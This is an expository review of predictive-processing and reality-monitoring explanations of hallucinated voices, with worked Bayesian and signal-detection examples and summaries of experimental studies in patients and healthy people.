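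Cassidy, Balsam and colleagues (2018) looked for misweighting in how people judge the length of tones. A listener who weights her expectations properly should rely on them less when they are imprecise. Unmedicated patients with schizophrenia who heard voices perceived the tones as close to the expected length even when their expectations were imprecise. This bias was related to excess dopamine function, which fits the common proposal that dopamine helps signal precision.

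Wilkinson sees another advantage in explaining voices this way. Theories that treat a hallucinated voice as misattributed inner speech have to explain why it sounds like a voice, since inner speech often seems to lack pitch, timbre and loudness. In predictive processing, what a person hears is the brain's best hypothesis about the source of its input. If the hypothesis is that a man is shouting, the experience should sound like a man shouting. Some theorists doubt that inner speech lacks these qualities. If they are right, the inner speech theories have less to explain.

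The phrase "strong prior" is less exact than it seems. In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) simulated listeners who decided on each trial whether a signal was present, as someone in a noisy subway station might decide whether she heard her name. The listeners combined what they heard with an expectation, which they updated after each trial. People who hallucinate tend to report more signals in such tasks and have more confidence in their false alarms, so Buck and colleagues looked for changes to the simulated listeners that produced both effects.

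Buck and colleagues first modelled a strong prior as slow learning, which makes a listener hold on to her expectations when the evidence contradicts them. Slow learning alone produced neither effect. It worked only when the listener also began by expecting that a signal was more likely than not. With normal learning, experience would correct that initial bias. The simulation supports a version of the strong-prior hypothesis in which people expect too many signals and revise this expectation too little. It does not predict what a hallucinated voice will say, because it models the level of hallucinations and not their content.

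### Weak priors

*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* uses the name "canonical" for a theory with the opposite imbalance, in which people with psychosis have priors that are too imprecise, sensory evidence that is too precise, or both. Several findings support this theory. People with psychosis tend to resist the many visual illusions that depend on prior expectations. They are also worse than others at following a smoothly moving target with their eyes, but better at tracking unpredictable changes in its motion.

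A weak prior would protect the listener in the example above. With a prior precision of 0.25 and a sensory precision of 4, she would estimate the loudness of the absent tone at only 0.06. Weak priors can cause hallucinations only if the misleading evidence comes from inside the brain, and the usual candidate is inner speech.

When a person speaks, her motor system sends a copy of the command to her auditory system. This copy, known as a corollary discharge or efference copy, predicts the sound of her voice and dampens the response to it. A similar prediction explains why most people cannot tickle themselves, and Wilkinson reports that people with schizophrenia can. *A primer on corollary discharges* extends the idea to inner speech, on the grounds that a signal from motor cortex precedes both inner speech and speaking aloud.

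Suppose inner speech produces auditory activity of strength 1. If the corollary discharge predicts 1, no error remains and the activity passes unnoticed. If it predicts 0, the whole signal becomes a prediction error. According to *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia*, the error then brings an otherwise silent percept into awareness, and the person can make sense of it only by attributing it to someone else.

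In *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 55 patients who were currently hearing voices, 44 patients who were not, and 43 healthy people. At a precise moment, each participant silently produced the syllable "ba" or "bi" while headphones played one of the two. In a control condition, participants only listened. Scalp electrodes recorded the N1, an early response of the auditory cortex to sound. In healthy people, the N1 was smaller when the inner syllable matched the one they heard, as if inner speech had predicted the sound. In patients who were hearing voices, the N1 was larger when the syllables matched.

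This supports a link between voices and abnormal prediction of inner speech, but it goes beyond what the researchers had expected. If the prediction were merely missing, a matching inner syllable should have made no difference. The larger response suggests that the inner syllable amplified the real one, though the theory does not yet explain how. The sound was also real on every trial, so the N1 shows how the brain handles inner speech during perception but not what happens when a voice appears in silence. A later study, *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, found that the normal suppression does not come from a change in how likely people think they are to hear a sound, so corollary discharge remains a possible cause.

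### Can both be right?

One way to reconcile the hypotheses is to let each explain a different feature of the same voice. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* suggests that the auditory system has a strong prior for speech, which turns noisy activity into words much as people see faces in clouds. Weak corollary discharge then explains why the words seem to come from someone else. In *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*, Leptourgos and Corlett (2020) propose something similar, with two parallel sets of predictions. One set cancels the sensory effects of a person's own actions, while the other compares possible causes of a sensation, including the person herself. When the cancelling fails, the brain compensates by relying more on its priors about causes, which produce the hallucination.

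Another proposal places weak and strong priors at different levels of the brain's hierarchy. Weak predictions about simple features may leave perception uncertain, so the brain relies more on abstract expectations about meaning. A fault low in the hierarchy can therefore make a normal prior higher up look strong. In the table of precisions, for example, a normal prior with a precision of 1 gets 80% of the weight if the signals reaching its level have a precision of 0.25 when they should have 4.

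The balance may also change as an illness develops. Delusions are often open to revision early in psychosis and fixed later. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* therefore suggests that weak priors help delusions form and strong priors keep them in place. *Computational Mechanism for the Effect of Psychosis Community Treatment* goes further and suggests that the dispute over strong and weak priors disappears once researchers account for level and timing.

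*Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* compared healthy people with people at high risk of psychosis and people in their first episode. Perceptual priors were weaker in the at-risk group than in the first-episode group, while cognitive priors were stronger in the first-episode group than in either other group. The strength of priors therefore varied with both their level and the stage of psychosis. Within the first-episode group, people who used perceptual priors less had more perceptual abnormalities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong perceptual priors cause hallucinations.

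A theory with several levels, several stages and two directions of error could also fit almost any result. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) acknowledges that a theory flexible enough to explain everything would be of little use, and calls for tasks that can measure priors at one level at a time. *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events* (Katagiri, Tagata and colleagues, 2026) still treats the division by level as a source of hypotheses to test.

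### Counting the same signal twice

Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève have proposed a related fault, which they call circular inference. Most long-range connections in the brain are excitatory, so a signal that travels up the hierarchy can come back down to where it started. Inhibition normally cancels this echo. If inhibition is too weak, the brain treats the echo as new information and counts the signal again.

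The error can run in either direction. In a descending loop, an expectation returns as apparent sensory evidence, so people see what they expect. In an ascending loop, sensory evidence returns as an apparent expectation, so people's expectations come to match what they see.

If some evidence favours one of two equally likely answers by 60% to 40%, someone who uses it once should be 60% confident. Someone who counts it three times cubes the odds of 3 to 2 and becomes 77% confident. Trusting the evidence more could not have this effect, because someone who trusts it completely should still be only 60% confident. Trusting it less would bring their confidence closer to 50%.

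*Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Duverne and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to test the theory. On each trial, 25 patients and 25 healthy people judged which of two lakes a red fish had come from. They first saw two baskets whose sizes showed how much the fisher preferred each lake, which gave them a prior. They then saw the evidence, which was the proportions of red and black fish in the lakes.

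When the lakes differed only slightly, patients became far more confident than the evidence justified. A model with loops fitted the answers much better than one that allowed only different weights, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Healthy people also showed some circularity, but less than patients did. *Circular inference in bistable perception* has since proposed that similar loops help make a Necker cube, an ambiguous line drawing, flip between two appearances in healthy viewers.

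The direction of the loops is a problem for the strong-prior hypothesis. Patients with stronger ascending loops had more severe hallucinations (a correlation of 0.47) and delusions (0.61). Descending loops, in which priors are mistaken for evidence, were no stronger in patients than in healthy people. Among the patients, they correlated with symptoms such as emotional withdrawal. Jardri and colleagues conclude that psychotic symptoms come from overcounting the evidence, not from dominant priors. However, everyone could see the fish clearly, so the task measured how people reason from what they see, and the loops involved in hearing a voice might be different.

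Circular inference is also hard to distinguish from misweighted precision when people estimate a quantity, as in the example of the tone. Counting a prior of precision 1 sixteen times gives the same estimate as assigning it a precision of 16. Jardri and colleagues accept that the effects of loops can look like those of changed weights in such cases. The faults still differ in the brain, since misweighted precision involves a wrong estimate of reliability and circular inference involves a failure to cancel signals that loop back, and they might call for different treatments.

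### What makes a percept feel real?

Bogacz's network contains only an estimate, prediction errors, and connections that scale the errors. If the estimated loudness of an absent tone settles at 0.8, the network has no other component to determine whether the tone is there. An accurate percept and a hallucination are the same kind of state, produced by the same process. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this point in Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Reality*, where he describes normal perception as controlled hallucination and hallucination as uncontrolled perception.

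Gershman objects that such theories do not explain why some contents feel real and others do not. In a wallpaper example he borrows from Ramachandran and Hirstein, people can be sure of the pattern behind their heads without seeming to see it. In terms of the formula, a person's brain could have a definite and very precise estimate of the wall behind her, so neither the estimate nor its precision explains why the wall at the edge of her vision feels real.

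Seth's group filmed a busy university square and altered the footage with an algorithm based on Google's DeepDream. The algorithm runs an object-recognition network backwards, changing the picture to fit what the network predicts. The network was good at recognising breeds of dog, so dogs appeared all over the square. People who watched the footage through a headset found it trippy but knew that it wasn't real. The experiment shows that filling a scene with strong predictions need not make them convincing, but it did not test the strong-prior hypothesis, because the viewers' own priors had not created the dogs.

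Seth replies that realness is part of the brain's best guess, though not every percept includes it. After looking at the sun, people see an afterimage without taking it for an object. People with derealisation, a psychiatric condition, experience their surroundings as unreal. Seth suggests that the brain usually includes realness because it helps guide action, since people respond more sensibly to an approaching bus if they experience it as real.

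Seth's earlier work suggests a mechanism for this in what people expect to see when they move. *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework* (Wilkinson, 2019) explains it by comparing a tomato on a table with a rotating tomato on a screensaver. Both look three-dimensional, because the viewer expects the hidden side to come into view as the tomato turns. Only the tomato on the table seems present in the room, because it is the only one whose far side she expects to see if she walks round it.

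Studies of virtual reality support Wilkinson's distinction. A crude scene that shifts as the viewer moves her head feels more present than a detailed one she explores with a joystick. At the edge of a virtual drop, people's heart rates rise more when the display follows their movements closely, but not when the picture is more realistic.

Gershman points out that people who cannot move their eyes can still tell real things from imagined ones. Wilkinson's version can account for this because it depends on what a person's brain expects would happen if she moved, even if she can't. In *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, Di Paolo (2014) finds Seth's proposal appealing but would shift the emphasis from models in the brain to the world itself. That would make hallucinations harder to explain, since there is no object in the world to contribute to them.

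The wallpaper remains a difficulty. People expect to see the wall behind them if they turn round, so on Wilkinson's account that wall should have presence too. Perhaps it does, since it seems to be part of the room, but this doesn't explain why nobody seems to see it. Predictive processing offers a simpler answer. The brain's guess about the edge of vision predicts what is reaching the eyes now, while its guess about the wall behind does not. When someone hallucinates a voice, the brain likewise predicts sound at the ears now. The sound does not arrive, but the brain gives the resulting error too little weight to correct the guess.

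If Seth is right that the brain infers realness, the theory needs to include an estimate of whether a thing is real as well as an estimate of what it looks or sounds like. Each would have its own prior and precision, so a fault could affect one without affecting the other. For example, a person might represent an imagined voice quite accurately and still be wrong about whether anyone was speaking.

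## Are the two explanations really different?

Misweighted precision makes the signal itself wrong, whereas failed reality monitoring is an error in judging whether the signal is real. That judgement is also an inference from uncertain evidence, with its own priors and precisions. If the brain makes it in the same way as it estimates the loudness of a tone, failed monitoring may just be misweighted precision at a higher level.

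### The case for compatibility

"Reality monitoring" can name a task without specifying how a person does it. Rappe and Wilkinson make this point about the accounts of the 1980s in *Counterfactual cognition and psychosis*, and predictive processing can supply a mechanism. In a version they take from Griffin and Fletcher, the brain estimates precision wrongly, so inner speech causes too much prediction error, as in the weak-prior account, and the person hears the speech as someone else's. Source monitoring is then an ability that the brain exercises by estimating precision.

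This reconciles source monitoring with predictive processing in general, but not with the strong-prior hypothesis, according to which a person hears a voice because the brain gives too little weight to the prediction error from a silent room.

Theorists also disagree about what a monitor should conclude from a large prediction error. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that it could be a sign of imagination, because real objects obey physics and rarely appear or vanish suddenly. If a polar bear suddenly appeared in a living room, most people would doubt that it was real. By that rule, a badly predicted inner sentence should seem imagined, which is the opposite of what Griffin and Fletcher's version requires. The two proposals may concern different predictions, since a sentence can surprise someone who didn't intend to say it and still fit her surroundings.

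### Presence as one more thing to infer

Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, offers a more exact way to merge the theories. In ordinary predictive coding, hypotheses such as "apple" and "orange" compete to explain the sensory data. Fleming adds a state above them, A, for whether anything is there at all. The state below it, W, stands for what is there, and has one value for "nothing" and many for the possible objects. With X for the sensory data, the probability of presence or absence is

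P(A | X) ∝ P(A) Σ_W P(W | A) P(X | W).

The sum runs over every possible object, so A doesn't specify which one is present. Fleming intends the model to explain how people decide whether to report being aware of something, but it also shows how a monitor could be part of a generative model.

One of his simulations uses gratings, which are patches of stripes tilted left or right. The model receives one reading for each tilt. A grating typically produces 1.5 on its own tilt and 0.5 on the other, while an empty screen typically produces 0.5 on both, and the noise has a variance of 1. Suppose the screen is empty and both readings are 0.5. If the model treats presence and absence as equally likely beforehand, the formula gives a 38% chance that a grating is there. If the prior odds favour presence by 3 to 1, the chance rises to 65%, and the model wrongly reports a grating.

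In this model, "strong prior" and "lax monitor" both describe a high value of P(A). P(A) is the prior probability of A, and A marks content as present, so when P(A) is too high, the model marks content as present too readily.

Precision connects the theories too. Fleming fixes the noise in his simulations but points out that a brain would have to estimate it. Suppose someone in a dark room is told there may have been a faint flash, and the activity in her early visual areas is the same whether her eyes are open or closed. If they were closed, she can still be sure that she saw nothing, because she knows that closed eyes supply no reliable evidence. Her judgement of presence therefore depends on an estimate of sensory precision. Dijkstra and colleagues likewise describe a monitor whose higher levels evaluate the precision of lower ones. Rappe (2022), in *Mental states and cognitive mechanisms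 in predictive agents*, makes a similar point from predictive processing, where a brain's generative model holds both its knowledge of the world and the knowledge it uses to set precision.

### The same answers from different faults

In the simplest case, we cannot tell the two theories apart from reports alone. Suppose a listener's internal evidence for a tone follows N(0,1) when there is only noise and N(1,1) when there is a tone, so d′ is 1. A neutral listener says "yes" when the evidence exceeds 0.5, where the two curves cross. Her false-alarm rate is 31% and her hit rate is 69%.

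Another listener believes that a tone is three times as likely as noise alone. Evidence of strength u favours a tone by a factor of e^(u − 0.5), so she should say "yes" whenever

3 × e^(u − 0.5) > 1, which means u > 0.5 − ln 3 ≈ −0.60.

Her false alarms rise to 73% and her hits to 95%. A second listener, who has no such expectation but whose criterion has moved to −0.60, gives the same answer on every trial when given the same evidence. So does a third, whose criterion stays at 0.5 but whose internal signals are all 1.10 units stronger. All three listeners have a d′ of 1 and a c of −1.10.

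Asking listeners how likely a tone is might help distinguish the two explanations. At u = −0.3, the listener who expects tones thinks there is a 57% chance of one. A listener with only a habit of saying "yes" would put it at 31%, if she answered honestly. But a failed monitor makes the signal seem real to the listener, beyond any effect on how she answers, so it would probably raise her confidence as well.

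Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow tails make a line look longer or shorter. They simulated ten observers who called a line "long" if it seemed longer than 6 cm. The tails changed each line's apparent length by 13% but did not change the observers' rule. The simulated illusion was therefore purely perceptual, yet it changed c and not d′. When they instead simulated observers who saw the lines correctly but used a different cut-off, they got similar values.

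Witt and colleagues limit the ambiguity to cases where a bias shifts the evidence on both kinds of trial. If the bias strengthens only the response to a real signal, d′ changes, and any change in c reflects the decision alone. They expect this in experiments that compare a signal with its true absence. Hallucination is an exception, because a prior that creates a tone out of silence must change the response when only noise is present. If the prior had affected only real tones, false alarms would have stayed at 31%.

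A strong prior can reduce sensitivity if more noise enters after the brain has combined prior and evidence. Suppose the prior gets 80% of the weight, as it did for the faulty listeners in the silent-headphones example. The effect of a real tone on the estimate and the noise from the input both shrink to a fifth of their original size, so d′ stays at 1. But if later processing adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, d′ falls to 0.71, compared with 0.97 for a listener who gives the prior only 20% of the weight. Lowering the reality threshold would not reduce d′. A strong prior followed by added noise could explain why the hallucination-prone listeners tested by Batkovskyte and colleagues had both a lower criterion and lower sensitivity, but so could a monitor that had become both noisier and more lenient.

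### What could keep them apart

The most direct difference is that a strong prior changes the first-order representation, whereas a failed monitor can leave it unchanged and mislabel it. Researchers have to measure inside the system to find out which has happened. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* reaches the same conclusion about people whose judgements shift after long exposure to a stimulus. A changed criterion and changed internal responses explain the shift equally well unless researchers can measure the internal state.

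Careful experiments can narrow the options without such a measurement. Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, gave people cues about the tilt of striped patches either before or after the patches appeared. A later cue can affect only the decision, yet it shifted the criterion more than an earlier one did, and neither sensitivity nor the way people used the evidence differed between the two. Expectation can therefore produce a large bias without changing the sensory signal. But the participants were judging visible patterns, so the experiment doesn't show what expectation does when nothing is there. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, changed which response went with which percept, which should separate a preference for one response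 from a bias in the evidence.

Another difference is whether a fault in the monitor can spare perception. Fleming predicts that silencing the brain's awareness state could change reports of seeing without affecting how well people tell stimuli apart. The formula for his gratings shows why. Given the readings, the odds of a left tilt against a right one are

P(left | X) / P(right | X) = [P(left | present) P(X | left)] / [P(right | present) P(X | right)].

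P(A) has cancelled out, so even a badly wrong prior for presence cannot change the model's choice of tilt, but a wrong estimate of precision can. Suppose the model's prior makes a left tilt twice as likely as a right one, and the model then receives the readings typical of a right tilt. With the correct precision, it gives "right" a probability of 58%. If its estimate of precision is a quarter of the true value, this probability falls to 39% and the model chooses left. The same error would not change the choice if the prior made both tilts equally likely. Intact discrimination therefore does not rule out misweighted precision unless the test included unequal priors for the two tilts.

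This model also shows that changing a monitor can change the percept. P(A) affects the choice between a grating and nothing, though not the choice between left and right. Fleming's awareness state also generates content when the model runs from the top down. Michel's pointer with a label separates monitor from percept more cleanly, because changing the label does not affect the activity it points to.

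The range of content affected is a third kind of evidence. A monitor that judges only reliability should apply the same rule to words, tones and red dots, so a fault in that rule should make many kinds of imagined content seem real. By contrast, a strong prior for speech should produce voices without making imagined dots seem real. The difference is weaker in practice, because a prior that something is present can be as general as any monitor, giving too little weight to auditory input would affect all sounds, and a brain might have several monitors. Fleming mentions recordings from monkeys that reported whether a faint shape was present. Separate groups of prefrontal neurons tracked "present" and "absent" across a variety of shapes, regardless of the movement the monkeys would use to answer. This suggests a signal for presence that is partly independent of content, but the experiment tested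 only vision.

### A false label that strengthens the signal

In the account so far, the monitor receives sensory signals but does not change them. Dijkstra and colleagues consider a feedback loop in which the monitor's judgement strengthens sensory signals labelled "real" and weakens those labelled "imagined". This could explain the Perky effect, because people who believe they are imagining would weaken the signal from a faint real picture. They cite two studies in which confidence in a perceptual decision biased later sensory processing towards that decision. A cross-cultural study found that people were more likely to have visions if they gave them religious meaning and thought the mind was open to the world. Neither finding directly shows that judging a signal to be real or imagined changes its strength, and Dijkstra and colleagues call for experiments to test this.

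The loop can turn a small change in the threshold into a large change in the signal. As an invented example, suppose each pass strengthens a signal labelled "real" by 20% and weakens any other by 20%, and an imagined voice starts at 0.9. With a healthy threshold of 1, the voice fades to 0.72 and then to 0.58. If the threshold drops slightly, to 0.85, the voice grows to 1.08 and then to 1.30.

After a single pass through the loop, the voice is strong enough for a healthy monitor to accept, so repairing the monitor at that point would not remove the hallucination. A researcher who examined the repaired system would find an abnormally strong first-order signal and a properly working monitor, even though the monitor's earlier failure had caused the hallucination. The loop can also start with an overactive sensory area, whose signals a healthy monitor accepts and strengthens. Both histories end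 in much the same state, so the order of events is the best evidence of the cause.

The monitor and the senses may also contribute different parts of a hallucination. Dijkstra and colleagues consider the possibility that sensory processing determines whether something feels real, while higher areas determine whether the person believes it. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost sight see things they know are not there, and researchers have mostly linked these visions to spontaneous activity in sensory areas. Alternatively, one frontal system may determine both the feeling, by an automatic route, and the belief, by a deliberate one. On that view, people with the syndrome should also have an abnormality in the automatic route.

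### Possibilities mistaken for facts

Rappe and Wilkinson start from the idea that healthy brains constantly form hypotheses about things that are not the case, such as what would happen if one bit into an apple, or how yesterday might have gone. They suggest that the brain explores such a possibility by temporarily changing its precision weights so that it can treat the hypothesis as accepted. It must then keep track of which parts of its model concern the actual world. If it loses track, it may treat a possibility as a fact, and the person may hallucinate.

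In this account, misweighted precision is a normal part of imagining, and the monitor keeps it from affecting perception. A monitoring failure would let these temporary weights control perception. Someone who measured only the weights would find a strong prior and might miss the reason for it.

Rappe and Wilkinson also reject equating "from me" with "not real". A brain constructs much of what a person correctly perceives, as when a listener fills in a speech sound hidden by a cough. They think the useful distinction is between what is actual and what is merely possible. A monitor that identified the source of every signal perfectly could still fail to draw that distinction.

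They prefer this to a general shift in precision partly because the fault can be selective. A person could lose track of one set of possibilities and hear voices without having delusions. A selective fault would also explain how someone with autism can hallucinate. This is hard to explain with the strong-prior hypothesis, because some theorists think autistic perception gives too much weight to sensory evidence.

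Rappe and Wilkinson's scheme also includes breakdowns that do not involve a monitor mistaking possibility for fact. A person may be unable to reach the hypotheses that fit her situation, as they think happens in dreams. She may generate too few alternatives, which would make her surroundings seem flat. Or the features that make perception feel real may change on their own, as in derealisation. Rappe and Wilkinson call their contribution speculative and leave open how the monitor works. They also accept that, depending on how it works, a monitoring failure may closely resemble a failure to estimate precision.

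### A network that monitors mismatch

Kawato and Cortese specify a monitor's computations more precisely in the "cognitive reality monitoring network" they introduced in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (2021). The network contains many pairs of models. In each pair, an inference model derives a more abstract description from detailed signals, and a generative model predicts the signals that description should produce. The mismatch between the two models is a prediction error.

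As Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, explain, a gating network in the prefrontal cortex turns these errors into "responsibility signals". A pair with a small mismatch receives a high responsibility, which gives it more influence over perception, action and learning. A prior for each pair scales the result. A simple version of the calculation is

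λ_i = p_i e^(−E_i) / Σ_j p_j e^(−E_j),

where λ_i is the responsibility of pair i, p_i its prior and E_i its mismatch.

Suppose one pair represents a voice and has a mismatch of 2, while another represents background noise and has a mismatch of 1. With equal priors, the voice gets a responsibility of 27%. Prior odds of 3 to 1 in its favour raise this to 52%. It also rises to 52% if the priors stay equal but the gating network wrongly calculates the voice's mismatch as 0.9. A strong prior or a faulty monitor can therefore give the voice the higher responsibility, and the responsibility signal doesn't show which was the cause. Unlike in the listener example, however, the priors and mismatches are separate quantities inside the network, so someone who could inspect them would know which was wrong.

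Cortese and Kawato connect the gating network to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, but mismatch between the generative and inference models may be a poor guide to reality. During vivid imagery, the generative model produces the lower-level activity that the inference model takes as input, so the two could match closely even without an external stimulus. The monitor would need another cue to detect this, such as a record of whether the activity began at the senses.

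Cortese and Kawato also expect the network to have separate signals for domains such as colour, motion and memory, and a general signal above them. The signals should be correlated but distinct. Damage near the bottom of the network might then look like a fault in colour perception, while damage at the top would affect judgements in every domain.

### When the question has an answer

It makes sense to ask which fault caused a hallucination in a given system only if the system meets these conditions:

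1. One state represents what is there, and a different state marks that representation as real.
2. The mark can change while the representation stays the same, and the weights on prior and evidence can change while the rule for marking stays the same.
3. The mark affects what the system reports or does.
4. The same rule for marking covers several kinds of content. Otherwise, a lax monitor for voices would be very hard to distinguish from a prior in favour of voices.
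5. The prior and the evidence have a true reliability with which to compare the weights. Without one, nobody can say that the weights are wrong.

Finding the answer also requires access to the system's internals. An experimenter must measure or set the representation and the mark separately and, if there is a loop, block the feedback or record which part went wrong first. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers took a useful step by changing a language model's hidden state while keeping its input text constant. If the model's report then changes, the report depends on the internal state, but showing that a separate monitor produced it requires a further test.

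Bogacz's network fails the first condition because it has no state that marks an estimate as real, so a failed monitor cannot explain its errors. Michel's imaginary robot has separate sensors and a monitor, and if the monitor uses one rule for all the sensors, an engineer could find out which part was at fault. Fleming's model has separate states for presence and content, but they belong to one inference and affect each other. For that model, the useful question is whether the error is in the prior for presence, the prior for a particular content, or the estimate of precision.

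## What do studies of people and animals show?

Researchers compare people who hallucinate with people who don't, or induce false percepts and look for what accompanies them, because they cannot directly set a healthy person's reality threshold or the precision of their priors. They cannot tell a strong prior from a lax criterion by reports alone, so most of these experiments fit one theory somewhat better without ruling out the other.

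### Imagining a pattern while looking at noise

Perky's experiment is hard to repeat because it works only once on each person. Anyone who learns that a real picture may appear starts looking for it. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, got round this by testing hundreds of people online and asking each the crucial question only once. The participants watched flickering noise while imagining a grating that tilted left or right, and they rated the vividness of their image from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, a real grating, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or the opposite way, faded in until it was barely detectable. Each participant then said whether a grating had really been on the screen.

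In an analysis of 272 people, 41% judged the real grating to be real when it matched the one they imagined, compared with 25% when it did not match.

If the brain kept imagery and perception apart, a match should have made no difference. If it discounted sensations that agree with what a person intends to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, a match should have made people less likely to call the grating real. Only a model in which the two signals add together predicted the increase. In this model,

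P = V + αX,

where V is the strength of the imagery, X is the sensory signal and α scales the sensory signal. A person judges the grating real when P exceeds a fixed reality threshold. Her vividness rating depends on the same sum, so people who judge the grating real should also report more vivid imagery. They did: in the matching condition they gave an average rating of 3.12, against 2.16 from people who thought they had only imagined it.

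Some participants may have rated the real grating by mistake when asked about their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and showed no grating. About 40 of them still reported one, and they again rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than the others did (2.80 against 2.29).

Dijkstra and Fleming excluded anyone who reported a grating with the wrong tilt, which removed 36 people from the first experiment. When the real and imagined gratings differed, this rule excluded anyone who took the imagined one for real, so the figure of 25% understates how often people in that group believed they had seen something. The rule removed 23 people from the second experiment, presumably because they reported the tilt they had not imagined. If people who were guessing chose the two tilts equally often, about 23 of the 40 remaining false reports would also be guesses.

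One result is also hard to explain with a fixed threshold. People who mistook the real grating for imagination had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials than those who recognised it (2.48 against 2.11, a difference that was only just significant). With a fixed threshold, more vivid imagery should have made people readier to call the matching grating real. When there was no grating, people with more vivid imagery made more false reports. Mistakes in both directions suggest that vivid imagery reduces sensitivity, making imagined and perceived signals harder to tell apart.

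The experiments favour a monitor that relies on signal strength over one that relies on a person's intentions, but not a failed monitor over a strong prior. In Dijkstra and Fleming's model, imagery adds to the sensory signal in the same way that the logarithm of the prior odds adds to the logarithm of the evidence in Bayesian inference. If imagining a grating leads people to expect one, the same equation describes the effect of a prior. An earlier paper, *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021), found that matching imagery made people more willing to report a pattern, which either a failed monitor or a strong prior could explain. Asking people how sure they are may not help either, since Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) report in their title that *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

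### A signal for reality in the visual system

Dijkstra's group then looked for the reality threshold in the brain. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), they concluded that people judge reality from the combined strength of imagery and perception in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the temporal lobe. In the experiment, as described in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails*, 26 people lay in a scanner and searched noise for a faint pattern that was present on half the trials. At the same time, they imagined either that pattern or a different one. When the patterns matched and the imagery was vivid, people more often reported a pattern that was absent. Strong activity in the fusiform gyrus predicted that they would call the pattern real, whether or not it was.

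When people said that a pattern was real, activity rose together in the fusiform gyrus and the anterior insula, a region folded in behind the frontal lobe. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports the researchers' interpretation that the fusiform gyrus adds up imagery and perception into a "reality signal", which the anterior insula compares with a threshold to produce a yes-or-no judgment.

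That arrangement closely resembles the one in monitor theory, with a first-order signal in one place and a mark of its reality in another. But the participants' mistakes seem to have started with the signal. They took their imagery for real when fusiform activity was unusually strong, so the insula may have been responding normally to an abnormal signal. The study is therefore better evidence that people have a monitor than that hallucinations come from a broken one. Dijkstra accepts that either too strong a signal or too low a threshold could cause hallucinations. She suspects that the threshold is at fault in schizophrenia, because researchers have linked the condition to abnormalities in the prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula.

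Brain scans also don't show whether activity in the insula produces the judgment that a pattern is real or reflects a judgment made elsewhere. Dijkstra wants to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether things then seem more real, though she calls this technically very difficult. If they did, that would show that the sensory signal affects how real things seem. It would not settle the dispute between the theories, because under both, a stronger sensory signal should make people report more patterns.

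There is also limited evidence on how general the monitor is. Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed scans of 35 people who had rated how vividly they imagined pictures and how clearly they saw pictures flashed on a screen. Both ratings tracked activity in the anterior insula and two frontal regions. A classifier trained to tell strong from weak experiences in one task was only 52% to 53% accurate in the other, where guessing would give 50%. So the brain may have a common code for the strength of an experience, whatever its source, but its signal in these scans was very weak.

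### Remembering where a word came from

Much of the older evidence for failed monitoring comes from memory tests like the one Bentall and colleagues gave their patients. A 2013 meta-analysis of such studies by Brookwell, Bentall and Varese found that patients who hallucinate are more likely than other people to attribute something they generated themselves to an outside source, according to *Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017). The size of the effect is uncertain. *Measurement practices in hallucinations research* (Smailes, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2021) notes that the median clinical study in the meta-analysis had 30 participants, which gives a reasonably precise estimate only if the true correlation is around 0.7.

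If hallucinations lie on a continuum that runs through the whole population, healthy people who are prone to them should show the same bias. Garrison and colleagues gave 677 people a questionnaire and invited back 25 with high scores and 22 with low scores. These participants studied familiar word pairs such as "bacon and eggs". Either the participant or the experimenter read each pair aloud. Half the pairs showed only the first letter of the second word, so the reader had to supply the rest. The participants then had to remember whether they had seen or imagined the second word, and who had read the pair aloud.

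The two groups did equally well. The hallucination-prone group correctly remembered whether a word had been seen or imagined about 84% of the time, and the other group 85%. They correctly remembered who had spoken 93% and 92% of the time, respectively. A second experiment, in which 124 people tried to remember whether they had said a word pair aloud or silently, also found no reliable link with hallucination-proneness. *Intentional inhibition but not source memory is related to hallucination-proneness* (Alderson-Day, Smailes and colleagues, 2019) also found no effect of source memory in a university sample.

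*Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (Moseley, Aleman and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test, a preregistered study that compared memory for sources with the detection of speech in noise in 1,394 people at 11 sites and online. In the memory task, participants heard some words and imagined hearing others, then had to say which was which. People who reported more hallucinatory experiences were no more likely to remember an imagined word as one they had heard. The correlation was 0.02, and a further test ruled out any correlation as large as 0.1.

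The 594 people tested in laboratories also listened to 72 bursts of noise, half of which contained speech. On this task, people with more hallucinatory experiences made more false alarms (a correlation of 0.14) and more hits (0.18), so their criterion for reporting speech was lower. Their sensitivity was about the same as other people's, though the study could not rule out a small deficit. The correlation with false alarms is weak, since they account for about 2% of the variation in hallucinatory experiences. Reports of a difficult childhood predicted those experiences better (0.24).

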